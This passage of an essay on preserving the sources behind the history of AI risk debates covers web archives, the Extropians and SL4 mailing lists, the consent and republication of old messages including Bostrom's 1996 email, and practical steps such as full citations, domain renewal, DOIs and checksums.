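Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, replied in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) that the service is for human readers, limits how fast anyone can download pages, and monitors for scraping. On 1 June 2026, the Internet Archive also asked the public, in *Keep the News in the Wayback Machine* (2026), to sign an open letter to news organisations.

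None of the publishers could give Nieman Lab direct evidence that an AI company had taken their articles from the Wayback Machine. The Internet Archive's *FAQ* on the dispute therefore calls their concerns "unfounded" and cites Nieman Lab reporter Andrew Deck, who said only that many publishers had no direct evidence and were acting as a precaution. Publishers would struggle to get such evidence because scraping of the Wayback Machine would show up in the Archive's logs, not theirs. Their fear is reasonable, although blocking the Archive will do little to stop companies that scrape news sites directly.

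Some publishers may have had another reason to dislike the Wayback Machine. In 2021, before the current dispute, the New York Times added a crawler associated with the Archive to its list of unwelcome bots. The Intercept (2023) points out that comparisons of archived versions had sometimes embarrassed the paper by exposing changes to its articles. This does not show that the Times was trying to hide its edits, but a block hides them whatever the motive. The paper's own staff would miss the copies too. Graham says a senior researcher at the Times once thanked him for material they could not find in the paper's own archives.

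These blocks hardly affect the early AI risk record, which was mostly on mailing lists and small websites. They will matter more to anyone studying the 2020s, when newspapers covered AI heavily and much of the public argument took place on Reddit. The Archive's defences against scrapers can also hinder research. One reader complained in a comment on Techdirt of being locked out after opening two articles.

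Archives can also fail as organisations. WebCite, a service that scholars used to save pages they cited, stopped accepting new pages in 2019. In October 2024 attackers forced the Wayback Machine offline for several days. Book publishers and record companies have sued the Internet Archive over scanned books and old recordings. Large enough damages could have threatened the whole organisation, including its web archive, even though the cases were not about web pages.

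### Which kind of evidence is strongest?

A historian of AI risk often has to choose between an archived capture and another record of the same text, and which is better depends on the question.

| Evidence | What it shows best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by an independent archive | What an address contained by a certain date | Does not show when or by whom the text was written |
| Raw mailbox file | When people sent emails, to whom, and in reply to what | Whoever has the file can edit it |
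| Wiki revision history | The order and wording of edits, and which account made them | The site's owner controls it, and it may not survive a move |
| Mirror | The text of a whole site when someone copied it | Repeats any earlier changes and may add new errors |
| Participant's memory | Intentions and unrecorded conversations | Unreliable on dates and exact words |

A capture is usually the best of these for establishing what a public page said by a certain date, because its date comes from someone with no part in the dispute. A wiki's revision history is next best, and it is more complete than a series of captures because it records every edit, not just the versions a crawler happened to find. The history of the "Squiggle Maximizer" entry, for instance, shows both of Arnold's changes to who gets credit for the paperclip example. But readers have to trust the site's owner not to alter the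 history.

The appearance of an old wiki page is less reliable than its text. *Bringing Web Time Travel to MediaWiki* (2014) found that the software behind Wikipedia could display an old revision with current images and style sheets, even though it had the earlier versions. A diagram in a 2012 revision could therefore have been uploaded years later.

For emails, a raw mailbox file is better evidence than a capture of a list's web archive, because it has the full headers. But it is an ordinary text file, so anyone who has it can change it without leaving a trace. If two subscribers kept their copies separately and the same message is in both, word for word, it is very unlikely that either of them altered it.

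A mirror can be no more accurate than the copy it was made from. Dai's mirror of SL4 may exactly match the archive as it stood after July 2013 and still differ from what subscribers received in 2004. For the bulletin with the later domain name, a capture from before 2013 or a copy in a subscriber's mailbox would show whether the address had changed.

Memory is the weakest evidence for dates and wording. Yudkowsky's description of his first paperclip message does not match the message that survives from 2003. He may still have been right about what he meant, but no archived copy could settle that. Memory is more reliable when people describe something in front of them, as More did when he wrote about his files of early Extropians messages.

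## When should old messages not be republished?

Some mailboxes that could fill gaps in the record hold messages written on the understanding that they would stay private. Muehlhauser left out the Extropians messages from before 1998 for this reason, and believed that releasing them would require permission from everyone involved. Dai asked why they were supposed to be private, which list members had explained in messages they wrote in the 1990s.

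### What were Extropians subscribers promised?

Under the original rule, nobody could forward a message outside the list without its writer's permission. Ray Cromwell (1994), in *Re: This List--Public, Private, or Other?*, posted to the Cypherpunks list while the rule was still in force, called it "mainly just good manners", like not posting a private email to a public newsgroup. He said it also gave members a "safe-zone" where they could speak without worrying that their boss would see their words published on a CD-ROM. He thought the restrictions would have to stay until writing under a pseudonym was easier.

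The rule ended in the summer of 1996. On 3 August, More (1996) told subscribers in *Re: History/archive of list* that the list "has always been private, but now it's not". He was replying to Tim Freeman, who had argued that an anonymous remailer, which removes the sender's name from an email, protected people better than trusting every subscriber to keep quiet. More agreed and gave this as one reason for the change.

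By October the new policy was part of the welcome message, which the list's manager posted in *Re: Snipe Snipe Snipe* (McFadzean, 1996). The message warned subscribers that others might forward their posts and that everything would appear in a public archive. Staying subscribed counted as accepting the rules. The rules of 2001, as quoted in *List Rules Part 1*, added that the Extropy Institute took no responsibility for the "use or misuse" of posts.

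Muehlhauser was right that there had been an agreement, but it ended in 1996 and was less strict than he thought. Releasing the whole early archive would require everyone's permission, but releasing one message requires only the permission of its writer and anyone it quotes. On those terms, More invited members to add their best old posts to the public archive.

The change was probably less clear to subscribers than it is in the rules. McFadzean gave out the archive's address on 25 July, but a week later one active member asked whether the current list had an archive. Someone who had joined under the old rule and missed a message or two could have kept posting, thinking the list was private.

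### Could the early messages still be released?

In *History/archive of list*, Freeman (1996) expected that nobody would ever publish the messages from the list's first five years. Anyone who did would have to get permission from "a ton of people" or face their blame for not asking.

In *Old Extropians Archives*, Hanson (1996) proposed a way round this. One volunteer would collect everybody's private copies and their permission to publish. A program would then delete the messages of anyone who had not agreed, along with any quotations from them in other people's messages. Max More supported the plan and suggested that several people help to trace former members. He accepted that cutting quotations would leave some messages "slightly puzzling". Less than two weeks later, he asked the list who had suggested the idea and whether anyone had volunteered.

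A program like this can find quoted lines, because email software marks them, but it cannot find a paraphrase. It would also favour well-known people, who tend to be easier to trace. Permission is harder to get now than it was in 1996; Hal Finney, for example, died in 2014. Hanson's plan is still the best one available, because it keeps to the promise and would produce something historians could use.

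### Bostrom's message of August 1996

About a month after the public archive opened, Bostrom, then a 23-year-old graduate student in London, sent the list a message in a thread about offensive ways of speaking. In *Re: Offending People's Minds* (1996), he wrote that he liked repugnant statements as long as they were "logically correct". His example was the claim that Black people are "more stupid" than white people. He said he liked the sentence and thought it was true, explained that he meant average IQ, and used a racial slur to show how most people would hear it.

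The writer Émile Torres came across the message in 2022. Truthdig's *Nick Bostrom, Longtermism, and the Eternal Return of Eugenics* describes how Torres contacted everyone in the thread to check that the message was genuine, and one of them confirmed it. Torres also asked Bostrom's long-time colleague Anders Sandberg, who apparently warned Bostrom.

Bostrom published the message himself on 9 January 2023. In *Apology for an Old Email*, he called it disgusting, wrote that it did not accurately represent his views "then or now", and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours at the time. He explained that somebody was searching the archive for embarrassing material and he wanted to act before a smear campaign began.

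The whole thread is public, so readers can check Bostrom's account against it. The original message is dated 24 August, but two replies to it are dated 23 August, so the clock on his computer was probably a day fast. On 26 August he was still defending provocative words, and wrote that he would hate to give up "the most expressive part of my language". Four days later he suggested that a critic had misread a claim about averages as a claim about all Black people. The thread doesn't rule out an early apology for the slur, but these later messages are hard to reconcile with his statement that the original message did not represent his views even then, unless he meant only the contempt that readers saw in it.

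Sandberg wrote in Bostrom's defence that the message had become "significantly more offensive in the current cultural context". Standards may have changed, but the thread shows that several members objected to the message in 1996. Fred Moulton wrote that offering the sentence as an example of a truth was "at best confusing", and suggested that people choose examples about themselves. Sarah Marr argued that nobody can be uncompromisingly objective while trying to cause repugnance. Eric Watt Forste mostly worried that people would misunderstand such statements, and doubted that the benefits outweighed the drawbacks.

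The exact words also helped Bostrom's defenders. Bostrom was influential in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible, and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports the movement, put out a statement condemning the message. An anonymous commenter on *Brief note on why EA should be careful to remain inclusive* pointed out that the statement seemed to attribute to Bostrom a view he had not expressed, that Black people count for less. The commenter also cited a 1996 report by a committee of psychologists that described a gap in average test scores. The report found no support for a genetic explanation. Another commenter replied that the worst part was Bostrom's liking for the repugnant wording, which ruled out many of the more charitable readings.

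Much of the argument was about the apology, not the original message. *A personal response to Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* (2023) objects that Bostrom dwelt on the age of the message, what others had written on the list, and the danger of smears. Critics also disliked that he left open whether genes contribute to differences between groups. *[Linkpost] Nick Bostrom's "Apology for an Old Email"* treats whether a leader of the movement had held racist views for decades, and still did, as an important question. Some defenders answered that he had been a student, had apologised at the time, and should not pretend to a certainty he did not have.

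Oxford University condemned the views in the message "in the strongest terms possible", according to The Daily Beast's *Top Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Admits Writing 'Disgusting' N-Word Mass Email*. After an investigation, the university told Bostrom in August 2023 that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He added an extract of what it told him to the page with his apology. He chose the extract, and it has a gap in the middle.

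### When is an author's wish to be forgotten enough?

Bostrom wrote that it would probably have been best if all the words on the list had been "buried and forgotten". He thought people had taken up the good ideas elsewhere and the rest did not deserve to last. But the archive also contains evidence about the history of AI risk that is worth keeping, including his doubt in 1998 that superintelligent beings would necessarily be moral and the earliest known mention of the paperclip maximizer. If the list had disappeared, so would some of the best evidence that he reached his views independently of Yudkowsky.

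Lack of consent is a weak objection in his case, because the list was public by then and he did not claim otherwise in 2023. But he had joined in 1995, when it was still private, and may not have noticed the change. That is a reason to sympathize with him and to be careful with other people's messages from the same weeks, though it would not justify removing a message that its author has since published himself.

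His age when he wrote the message affects what it shows about him now, and so does the fact that the message was 26 years old. There is a stronger case for making allowances for Yudkowsky, who was 17 when he announced "Staring Into the Singularity" to the list. In both cases, a writer can allow for youth by giving the author's age and the date. Removing the text would also remove the evidence that the author was young when he wrote it.

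Republishing can also harm people who didn't write the message. Repeating a slur subjects readers to it, and The Daily Beast and Truthdig both removed this one without losing anything readers needed. Other messages may mention an illness, or a relative or colleague who never joined the list. Those relatives and colleagues could not have consented to the archive, and most have no public role that would justify the exposure.

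Republishing private correspondence needs a much better reason than republishing a post to a public list. Truthdig also quotes a leaked email by Scott Alexander, the psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, in which he asked the recipient never to tell anyone what he had said, "not even in confidence". Torres argues that the email shows what influential people really think about race and intelligence. That may be a matter of public interest, but Alexander, unlike Bostrom, had explicitly refused permission to share his message.

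### What happens when someone deletes a text on purpose?

In July 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future superintelligence might punish people who had known it could exist but had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned discussion of the subject for several years. The ban made the idea, now known as Roko's basilisk, far more famous than it would probably have been otherwise. Many people concluded that Yudkowsky believed the argument and was frightened of it. In 2014 he explained on Reddit that he had never thought it was correct, but had worried that some related idea might be harmful and thought it wrong to spread such ideas.

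Copies of the post defeated the purpose of the deletion, but they also let readers check the rumours. They show that Roko was worried about an AI designed to carry out humanity's wishes, a detail that popular versions usually leave out. They do not show why Yudkowsky deleted the post, so readers have to rely mainly on his later explanation. If he had left a short notice explaining the deletion and saying that he did not accept the post's argument, people would have had less to speculate about.

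Alexander took down Slate Star Codex in June 2020 because a New York Times reporter was planning to publish his full name. He feared for his safety and his work with patients, and he reasoned that without a blog there might be no story. He replaced the blog with a statement explaining this, and later restored the posts. In the meantime, readers could still find many of them in web archives. These copies did little to harm his main interest, keeping his name out of the newspaper, but a copy that linked the posts to his full name would have been more harmful.

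### What does European law require?

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied in the European Union since May 2018, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. For example, they may withdraw their consent when the use of the data depended on it, or object to the use when there is no overriding reason to continue. A signed mailing-list message is personal data. The United Kingdom has kept a similar law since leaving the EU.

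The right to erasure has exceptions, including one for freedom of expression and information. Another covers archiving in the public interest and scientific or historical research, but only if erasure would make that work impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one message out of 256,000 would rarely do that, although removing the March 2003 message about paperclips would do so for anyone studying where that example came from. Archivists and researchers who use this second exception must also have safeguards, such as keeping no more personal data than they need.

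The regulation's preamble describes "archiving in the public interest" narrowly, as the work of bodies with a legal duty to acquire and preserve records, such as national archives. A volunteer with a mirror of SL4 would probably have to rely on historical research or freedom of expression instead. The exemption for purely personal activity would not apply, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2003 that it does not cover publishing other people's data on the open web. The regulation may not apply to a mirror run from outside Europe, depending on the details. It does not protect the dead, so it would not be an obstacle to publishing Finney's messages, though the old promise to him might be.

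### Are there better choices than publishing or deleting?

In 2014 the same court considered a case about Google searches for a Spanish man's name, which brought up 1998 newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. It held that Google could be required to remove the links from those results, even if the newspaper kept the notices online. The court made an exception for cases where the public has a strong interest in the information, for example because the person has a role in public life.

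Until Dai made his mirror, the Extropians archive had a cruder version of this protection, since an employer who searched for a name on Google would not see the messages. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, a site from 2026, lets readers list everything a person wrote. This is very useful to historians, but it is close to what Cromwell feared in 1994. A good compromise would be to keep the site's own search and ask outside search engines not to index its author pages, although some crawlers ignore such requests.

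A restricted archive gives stronger protection. Only subscribers can read CRSI's *Email discussion list*, run by an academic network at Oxford, and they may not quote a message elsewhere without its writer's permission. This encourages people to speak freely, but outsiders cannot check what a member says about the discussion. A library could make such checks possible by admitting any researcher who agreed to similar terms.

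Removing writers' names from old messages works badly for a history of ideas, since the point is often to learn who said something first. The names are also easy to work out, because members quoted one another and many had a recognisable style or favourite subject. Removing names makes more sense for people whom a message only mentions.

For messages that are already public, an author's note is usually the best remedy. Someone who finds Bostrom's 1996 message in the old archive sees neither his apology nor the criticism of it. A note above the message, clearly separate from it, could link to both and leave the original text unchanged. The maintainer would have to confirm that the note came from the author, and other mirrors would still lack it.

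Delayed release suits the messages from the first five years of Extropians. Whoever still has them could give the full set to a library now, which would open it after a fixed period, and let former members release their own posts earlier. With a delay of fifty years, the messages from 1991 would become public in 2041. By then, most of the writers would no longer have an employer to worry about, but few would be available to explain what they had meant.

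## How can authors, site owners and the field keep sources findable?

A library could hold the early Extropians messages until 2041 only if somebody still had the files and handed them over. Most of the record behind AI risk arguments is easier to protect, because it is already public and costs almost nothing to copy. But somebody has to copy the pages before they disappear, and then keep the addresses working for decades.

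### What can authors do?

The best time for an author to save a web page is when citing it, because the author has it open and knows which passage matters. The Internet Archive's Save Page Now tool captures a page for free, usually within a few minutes. Perma.cc, a service run by Harvard Law School's library, also captures pages on request and gives each capture a short address that fits in a footnote.

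Both tools can fail on pages that require a login or block crawlers, and a capture that looks complete may lack the passage the author relied on. Opening the capture to check takes a few seconds. If the passage is missing, the author can save a PDF from the browser, though a PDF is weaker evidence because the author could have edited it.

A citation should give the addresses of both the live page and its archived copy, so that readers can still reach the source if either one disappears. Archiving services do sometimes close, and Peeep.us, one of those listed in *Archiving URLs*, was defunct by 2018.

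Robust Links, an approach that Macgregor and Davidson describe, puts the original address, the address of the archived copy and the date of the citation into one link that software can read. If the archived copy disappears too, software can use the original address and the date to look for a similar copy in another archive. But the extra information is in the page's code, so readers lose it when they print the page or copy its text into an email.

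Gwern Branwen has automated most of this work for his own website. One program collects the addresses of pages he visits or links to, submits them to the Internet Archive for capture, and downloads a copy of each page to his computer. Another tests the site's links every month so he can look for a replacement soon after one breaks.

He also estimated how many links would still work in 2070 if he did nothing. In March 2011 his site had about 2,200 links to pages outside Wikipedia. If 3 percent of the remaining links broke each year, about 17 percent (0.97^59) would still work in 2070, or roughly 365 links.

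Storing the copies is cheap. A year of Gwern's browsing takes up 30 to 50 gigabytes, which would have cost at most $2 to store at the 2011 price of 4 cents a gigabyte. Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the roughly 2.4 million visits his browser recorded between February 2014 and April 2017 to fewer than 40,000 addresses to save. The whole collection took up only 55 gigabytes after about six years.

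Gwern needs his own copies because he regularly finds that the Internet Archive has no capture of a dead page. But his download program does not run scripts, so it misses text that scripts load. His monthly check can also miss changes to a page that still works. The size of the collection doesn't show how many dead links he has restored.

### What does a full citation look like?

The Alignment Forum's entry on the squiggle maximizer credits Yudkowsky with mentioning the idea first "on the extropian's mailing list". The sentence gives no date or subject line, so if its link failed, a reader would have well over 100,000 messages to search. Adding a year helps only a little:

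> Yudkowsky, Extropians mailing list, 2003.

A full citation of the same message might look like this, with the writer filling in the details in parentheses:

> Eliezer S. Yudkowsky, email to the Extropians mailing list, 11 March 2003 (time and time zone), (subject line), (message identifier, if available). Cited for the words "pure computational intelligence devoted to manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Read on Wei Dai's mirror of the list archive, March 2003, message 4140 (live address). Archived copy: (address and date of capture).

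If the message number changes, a reader could still search for the author, the date or the quoted words. Quoting the exact words also limits what the citation can support, because anyone can see that this passage mentions paperclips but not molecular squiggles.

The time zone is included because archives can list the same email under different dates. For example, Yudkowsky sent an email from the US east coast just after midnight on 10 May 2003. The SL4 archive uses Mountain time, so it should list that email under 9 May.

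Documents that change, such as *Creating Friendly AI*, need a version number as well, because section numbers can differ between versions.

Writers who have not opened a source should say so, with a phrase such as "as quoted in" or "according to". For example, a writer who relied on Claude's report about the paperclip maximizer would have missed Yudkowsky's SL4 message from February 2004. Crediting the report would have shown readers where the mistake came from, though it would not have prevented it.

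A full citation takes perhaps five minutes, which is too long for every passing link but reasonable for a claim about who said something first. Some journals will cut the extra details to save space, but the author can put them in an online appendix, preferably one with its own persistent identifier.

### What should site owners do?

Macgregor and Davidson note that in 1998 Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the web, advised site owners to choose addresses that could stay the same for 20 to 200 years. This means leaving out anything likely to change, such as the name of a department or the software that runs the site.

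If a site has to move, the owner should redirect each old address to the page that replaced it. Redirecting every address to the home page is easier, but readers then have to search for the page themselves. Gwern calls redirects "broken links in disguise" because sites often drop them in a later change. He recommends updating links to the new address while the redirect still works.

Redirects can also hide what a site used to contain. *The Ephemeral Web and the Case for Proactive Archiving* (Yorulmazlar, 2026) gives the example of Yorulmazlar's old school in Tehran, which moved its website to a new domain. The old address sends visitors to the new site, which doesn't have the old pages, without any notice that they are missing. The school could have preserved those pages by capturing the old site before it set up the redirect.

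Yorulmazlar wrote a program that submits the new site's pages to the Wayback Machine, and ran it on GitHub for free. It ran about 580 times between mid-January and mid-April 2026, for about four hours each time. But GitHub turns off scheduled programs in public projects after 60 days without other activity, and Yorulmazlar didn't notice for 12 days that his had been turned off. The program also saved some pages more than fifty times without fully checking whether the captures were complete.

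He suggests that publishing software, such as WordPress, should instead capture a page whenever its owner makes a meaningful change. In autumn 2025, the Internet Archive and Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, had already released a free plugin that does much of this, the Wayback Machine Link Fixer. WordPress runs more than 40 percent of websites, according to the Internet Archive's *Preserving the Open Web* (2026), so such a tool could reach many small sites whose owners would never set up a program like Gwern's.

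The WordPress plugin *Internet Archive Wayback Machine Link Fixer* checks whether the Wayback Machine has copies of the pages on other websites that a site's posts link to, and requests captures of any that are missing. When a linked page disappears, the plugin sends visitors to the archived copy. It also captures the site's own posts each time the owner updates them, according to its page in the WordPress directory.

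Automattic's *Fixing Links with the Wayback Machine* (2026) presents the plugin as a fix for pages that move, sites that go offline and domains that expire. The plugin is less useful against content drift, because a page that has changed but still loads would probably not trigger the redirect. On an old blog, any new capture will show a linked page as it is now, which may not be what the blogger read. The Internet Archive's announcement gives no figures for how many links the plugin has repaired or how often it has sent readers to the wrong version.

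### Why keep the raw data?

Before closing or converting a site, the owner should export its raw data. For a mailing list this means the original emails, and for a forum it means the database, without private messages and email addresses. The export lets others rebuild the site and check whether anyone has changed it since.

The SL4 archive shows why this matters, because somebody almost certainly replaced the old domain name in it, as the 2004 bulletin suggested. In November 2002, Yudkowsky sent the Extropians list a link to one of his papers on singinst.org. In Dai's mirror of SL4, an email he sent five weeks later gives the paper's address as intelligence.org, the domain used from 2013. Hibbard's copy of an SL4 email that Yudkowsky sent in May 2003 still has singinst.org.

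It would have been safer to redirect the old domain, or to change the links only when displaying a page and leave the stored emails alone. With an untouched mailbox file, anyone could now restore the original text.

Site owners should keep revision histories. The old paperclip page on the LessWrong Wiki is still online and credits Bostrom, while the newer entry credits Yudkowsky. A reader with both pages and the newer entry's history can trace how the credit changed, but a reader who finds only one page will see only one of the names. Prominent links between the pages would help.

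When authors change their minds, adding a "superseded" notice is better than deleting or rewriting the text. A good notice includes the date it was added, an explanation of what the author no longer believes, and a link to a newer account. Yudkowsky's note on "Singularity Fun Theory" has the link but not the explanation. Copies saved before a notice was added won't include it.

### What would it cost to keep a domain until 2070?

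In 2011, Gwern estimated that renewing the SL4 domain would cost at least $8 a year, or more than $600 by 2070. At exactly $8, the 59 renewals from 2012 to 2070 would cost $472, so his total implies an average price of just over $10.

A reasonable figure for renewing a .org domain today is $15 a year, though prices vary between registrars, the companies that sell domain names. At that price, the 44 renewals from 2027 to 2070 would cost 44 × $15 = $660. If the price rose by 3 percent a year, the total would be

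15 × (1.03^44 − 1) / 0.03 = $1,336

Even the higher figure is only about $30 a year. Hosting a site of plain web pages adds little to that, and GitHub hosts Dai's Extropians mirror for free.

The larger risk is that the owner misses a renewal, perhaps because a bank card has expired or the owner has died. If the chance of that is 2 percent each year, the chance of getting through all 44 renewals is 0.98^44, or about 41 percent.

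Registrars usually let owners pay for up to ten years at once, which would reduce the number of renewals to about five. But people can easily miss a payment due only once a decade. If the risk at each renewal were 10 percent, the chance of keeping the domain until 2070 would be 0.9^5, or 59 percent. That is better, but it still leaves a 41 percent chance of losing the domain over a $15 fee. An organisation whose staff track renewals would improve the odds more than extra money.

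A lapsed domain can do more harm than a dead link. Gwern warns that spammers buy old domains to exploit the visitors who still follow links to them. Before letting a domain expire, its owner should therefore offer it to someone who will maintain the redirects.

### Do persistent identifiers solve the problem?

Mailing-list archives and institute reports can have persistent identifiers too. A repository such as Zenodo or Figshare stores the files and gives them a DOI. Readers can look up the DOI at doi.org, a central service that sends them to the last address the publisher registered.

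In *On the Persistence of Persistent Identifiers of the Scholarly Web*, Klein and Balakireva (2020) give the example of a chapter published by Springer. The central DOI service sends the reader to Springer's website, which redirects the reader twice more before the chapter appears. Springer controls every step after the first. If it moved the chapter without registering the new address or redirecting the old one, the DOI would lead to an error. Every citation that used the DOI would work again once someone registered the new address.

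Klein and Balakireva tested 10,000 DOIs with three kinds of simple automated request and the Chrome browser. From outside their institution, only 48.3 percent of the DOIs responded successfully to all four methods. From inside, where the network had access to some journal subscriptions, 66.9 percent did.

These figures measure how consistently publishers respond, so they don't mean that half of the articles are lost. In the Chrome test, which was closest to what a reader would do, about 88 percent of the DOIs worked from outside the institution and 90 percent from inside. Some of the failures were probably articles that required a subscription. DOIs also worked more often than the home pages of popular websites, 75 percent of which worked in Chrome.

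The inconsistency is a bigger problem for archives than for readers. Many crawlers make simple automated requests, and the most basic request for a full page, when sent from outside, succeeded for only 53 percent of DOIs. A publisher's server may therefore block a crawler from saving a page that people can open normally.

A DOI also depends on the repository behind it. Macgregor and Davidson cite a study by Strecker and colleagues that found 6.2 percent of the research data repositories in one registry had closed. They also cite evidence that repositories sometimes rely on funding that lasts only two to five years. An institute that expects to close should use a general repository that will outlast it, or make another organisation responsible for updating its DOIs.

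Reissuing web posts as a book is an older solution. The book of the Hanson and Yudkowsky debate has an ISBN, a standard number that identifies the edition. Unlike a DOI, an ISBN doesn't lead to a web address that can break, and readers can use it to look for the same edition elsewhere. But the book is MIRI's lightly edited version of the debate, so historians still need the original posts.

### How should the field keep copies?

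Keeping several copies helps most if different people control them. Suppose each of two copies has a 30 percent chance of disappearing by 2070. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 percent. If both copies are on the same service, and 10 percentage points of each copy's risk come from the service closing, the chance of losing both rises to about 14 percent. So two mirrors on GitHub protect a mailing list less well than one on GitHub and one at a university library.

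Open Philanthropy keeps a PDF copy of Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* on its website. It shows the page as it appeared on LessWrong on 31 May 2016, including the old menus and login box. LessWrong has since changed its software, so the PDF is useful evidence of what readers saw at the time.

A checksum, a short code that a program calculates from a file, helps people tell whether two copies are the same. With a modern method such as SHA-256, changing one letter gives a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. If somebody had published a checksum of the SL4 mailbox file in 2005, anyone given a file today could tell whether it was that version. The checksum would not show what had changed, so people would still need another copy for comparison.

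Archivists should calculate the checksum from the raw emails, not from the web pages. Hypermail prints the date it generated the archive at the bottom of each page, so rebuilding the archive would change every page's checksum even if the emails stayed the same. Archivists should also publish the checksum somewhere that the person who keeps the emails cannot edit.

Gwern also timestamps his local copies for free using Bitcoin, whose public ledger is extremely hard to alter. The timestamp shows, to within about a day, that a file existed by a certain date. It doesn't show that the file is genuine, because someone could invent a web page and then timestamp it.

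### Who should do the work?

The largest repair project is Turn All References Blue, whose bots find dead links in references on Wikipedia and other wikis and supply archived copies. The project had fixed more than 30 million broken links on hundreds of wikis by April 2026, according to the Internet Archive.

This is strong evidence that automatic repair can work at very large scale. It does not show how often the archived page supports the sentence that cites it, which a bot cannot easily judge. Bots also cannot help when no copy exists. The Internet Archive mentions a project called FABLE that looks for the new addresses of pages that have moved, which might help with reports from institutes that have closed.

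Volunteers have done much of the work of keeping the AI risk record findable, but they can't always continue it. *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* added the later messages soon after its programmer heard about them, but the programmer was not sure about promising regular updates.

Volunteer timelines are useful for finding sources but less reliable on who had an idea first. The *Timeline of AI safety* by Timelines aims to be comprehensive for the period before 2000 and is more selective after that, so a text from 2003 may be missing only because the editors thought it less notable. The timeline still states that Bostrom's 2003 paper introduced the paperclip maximizer.

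Interviews can recover information that was never on the web, as an email from Edward Fredkin did for the tank story. Fredkin died in 2023, so nobody can ask him who gave the talk. Interviewers should first ask people what they remember, then show them their old messages and ask again. Recording both answers would help historians separate what people remembered from what they worked out after seeing the messages.

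A paid custodian could coordinate these efforts. They would renew domains, test redirects, check that automatic captures were still running and reply to people offering old files. One day a month at $400 a day would cost $4,800 a year, which the field could afford, since it is a tiny fraction of Open Philanthropy's grants to the Future of Humanity Institute. The custodian should work for a library or another institution that would appoint a successor, because otherwise the work could end when one person left.

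### Which steps should come first?

The most urgent steps are cheap ones that prevent permanent losses.

| Order | Step | What happens if nobody does it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ask early members for unpublished Extropians messages, and Yudkowsky for SL4's raw mailbox file | The only copies may be lost with old disks | A few emails |
| 2 | Capture cited pages that are still live but have no archived copy | The text may vanish with the page | Free, and a few minutes per page |
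| 3 | Interview early participants | Their knowledge dies with them | About a day each |
| 4 | Deposit public list archives and reports, with checksums | The text depends on the few existing copies | A few days |
| 5 | Renew old domains and test redirects | Citations stop working, though most texts survive | About $15 a year per domain, plus regular checks |
| 6 | Complete the citations in existing books and papers | Readers waste time, but someone can do this later | About five minutes per citation |

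People can hand over private messages now and settle questions of consent later, because asking for a mailbox does not commit anyone to publishing it. Web archiving could start with the web-only references in the debate book and in the survey by Sotala and Yampolskiy.

Domains rank below the deposits because a reader who knows a text's title and author can still find it at another address, provided somebody has kept a copy. There is still a good case for ranking domains higher, because if a stranger buys a lapsed domain, the old owner may never get it back, and every printed link to it will be wrong.
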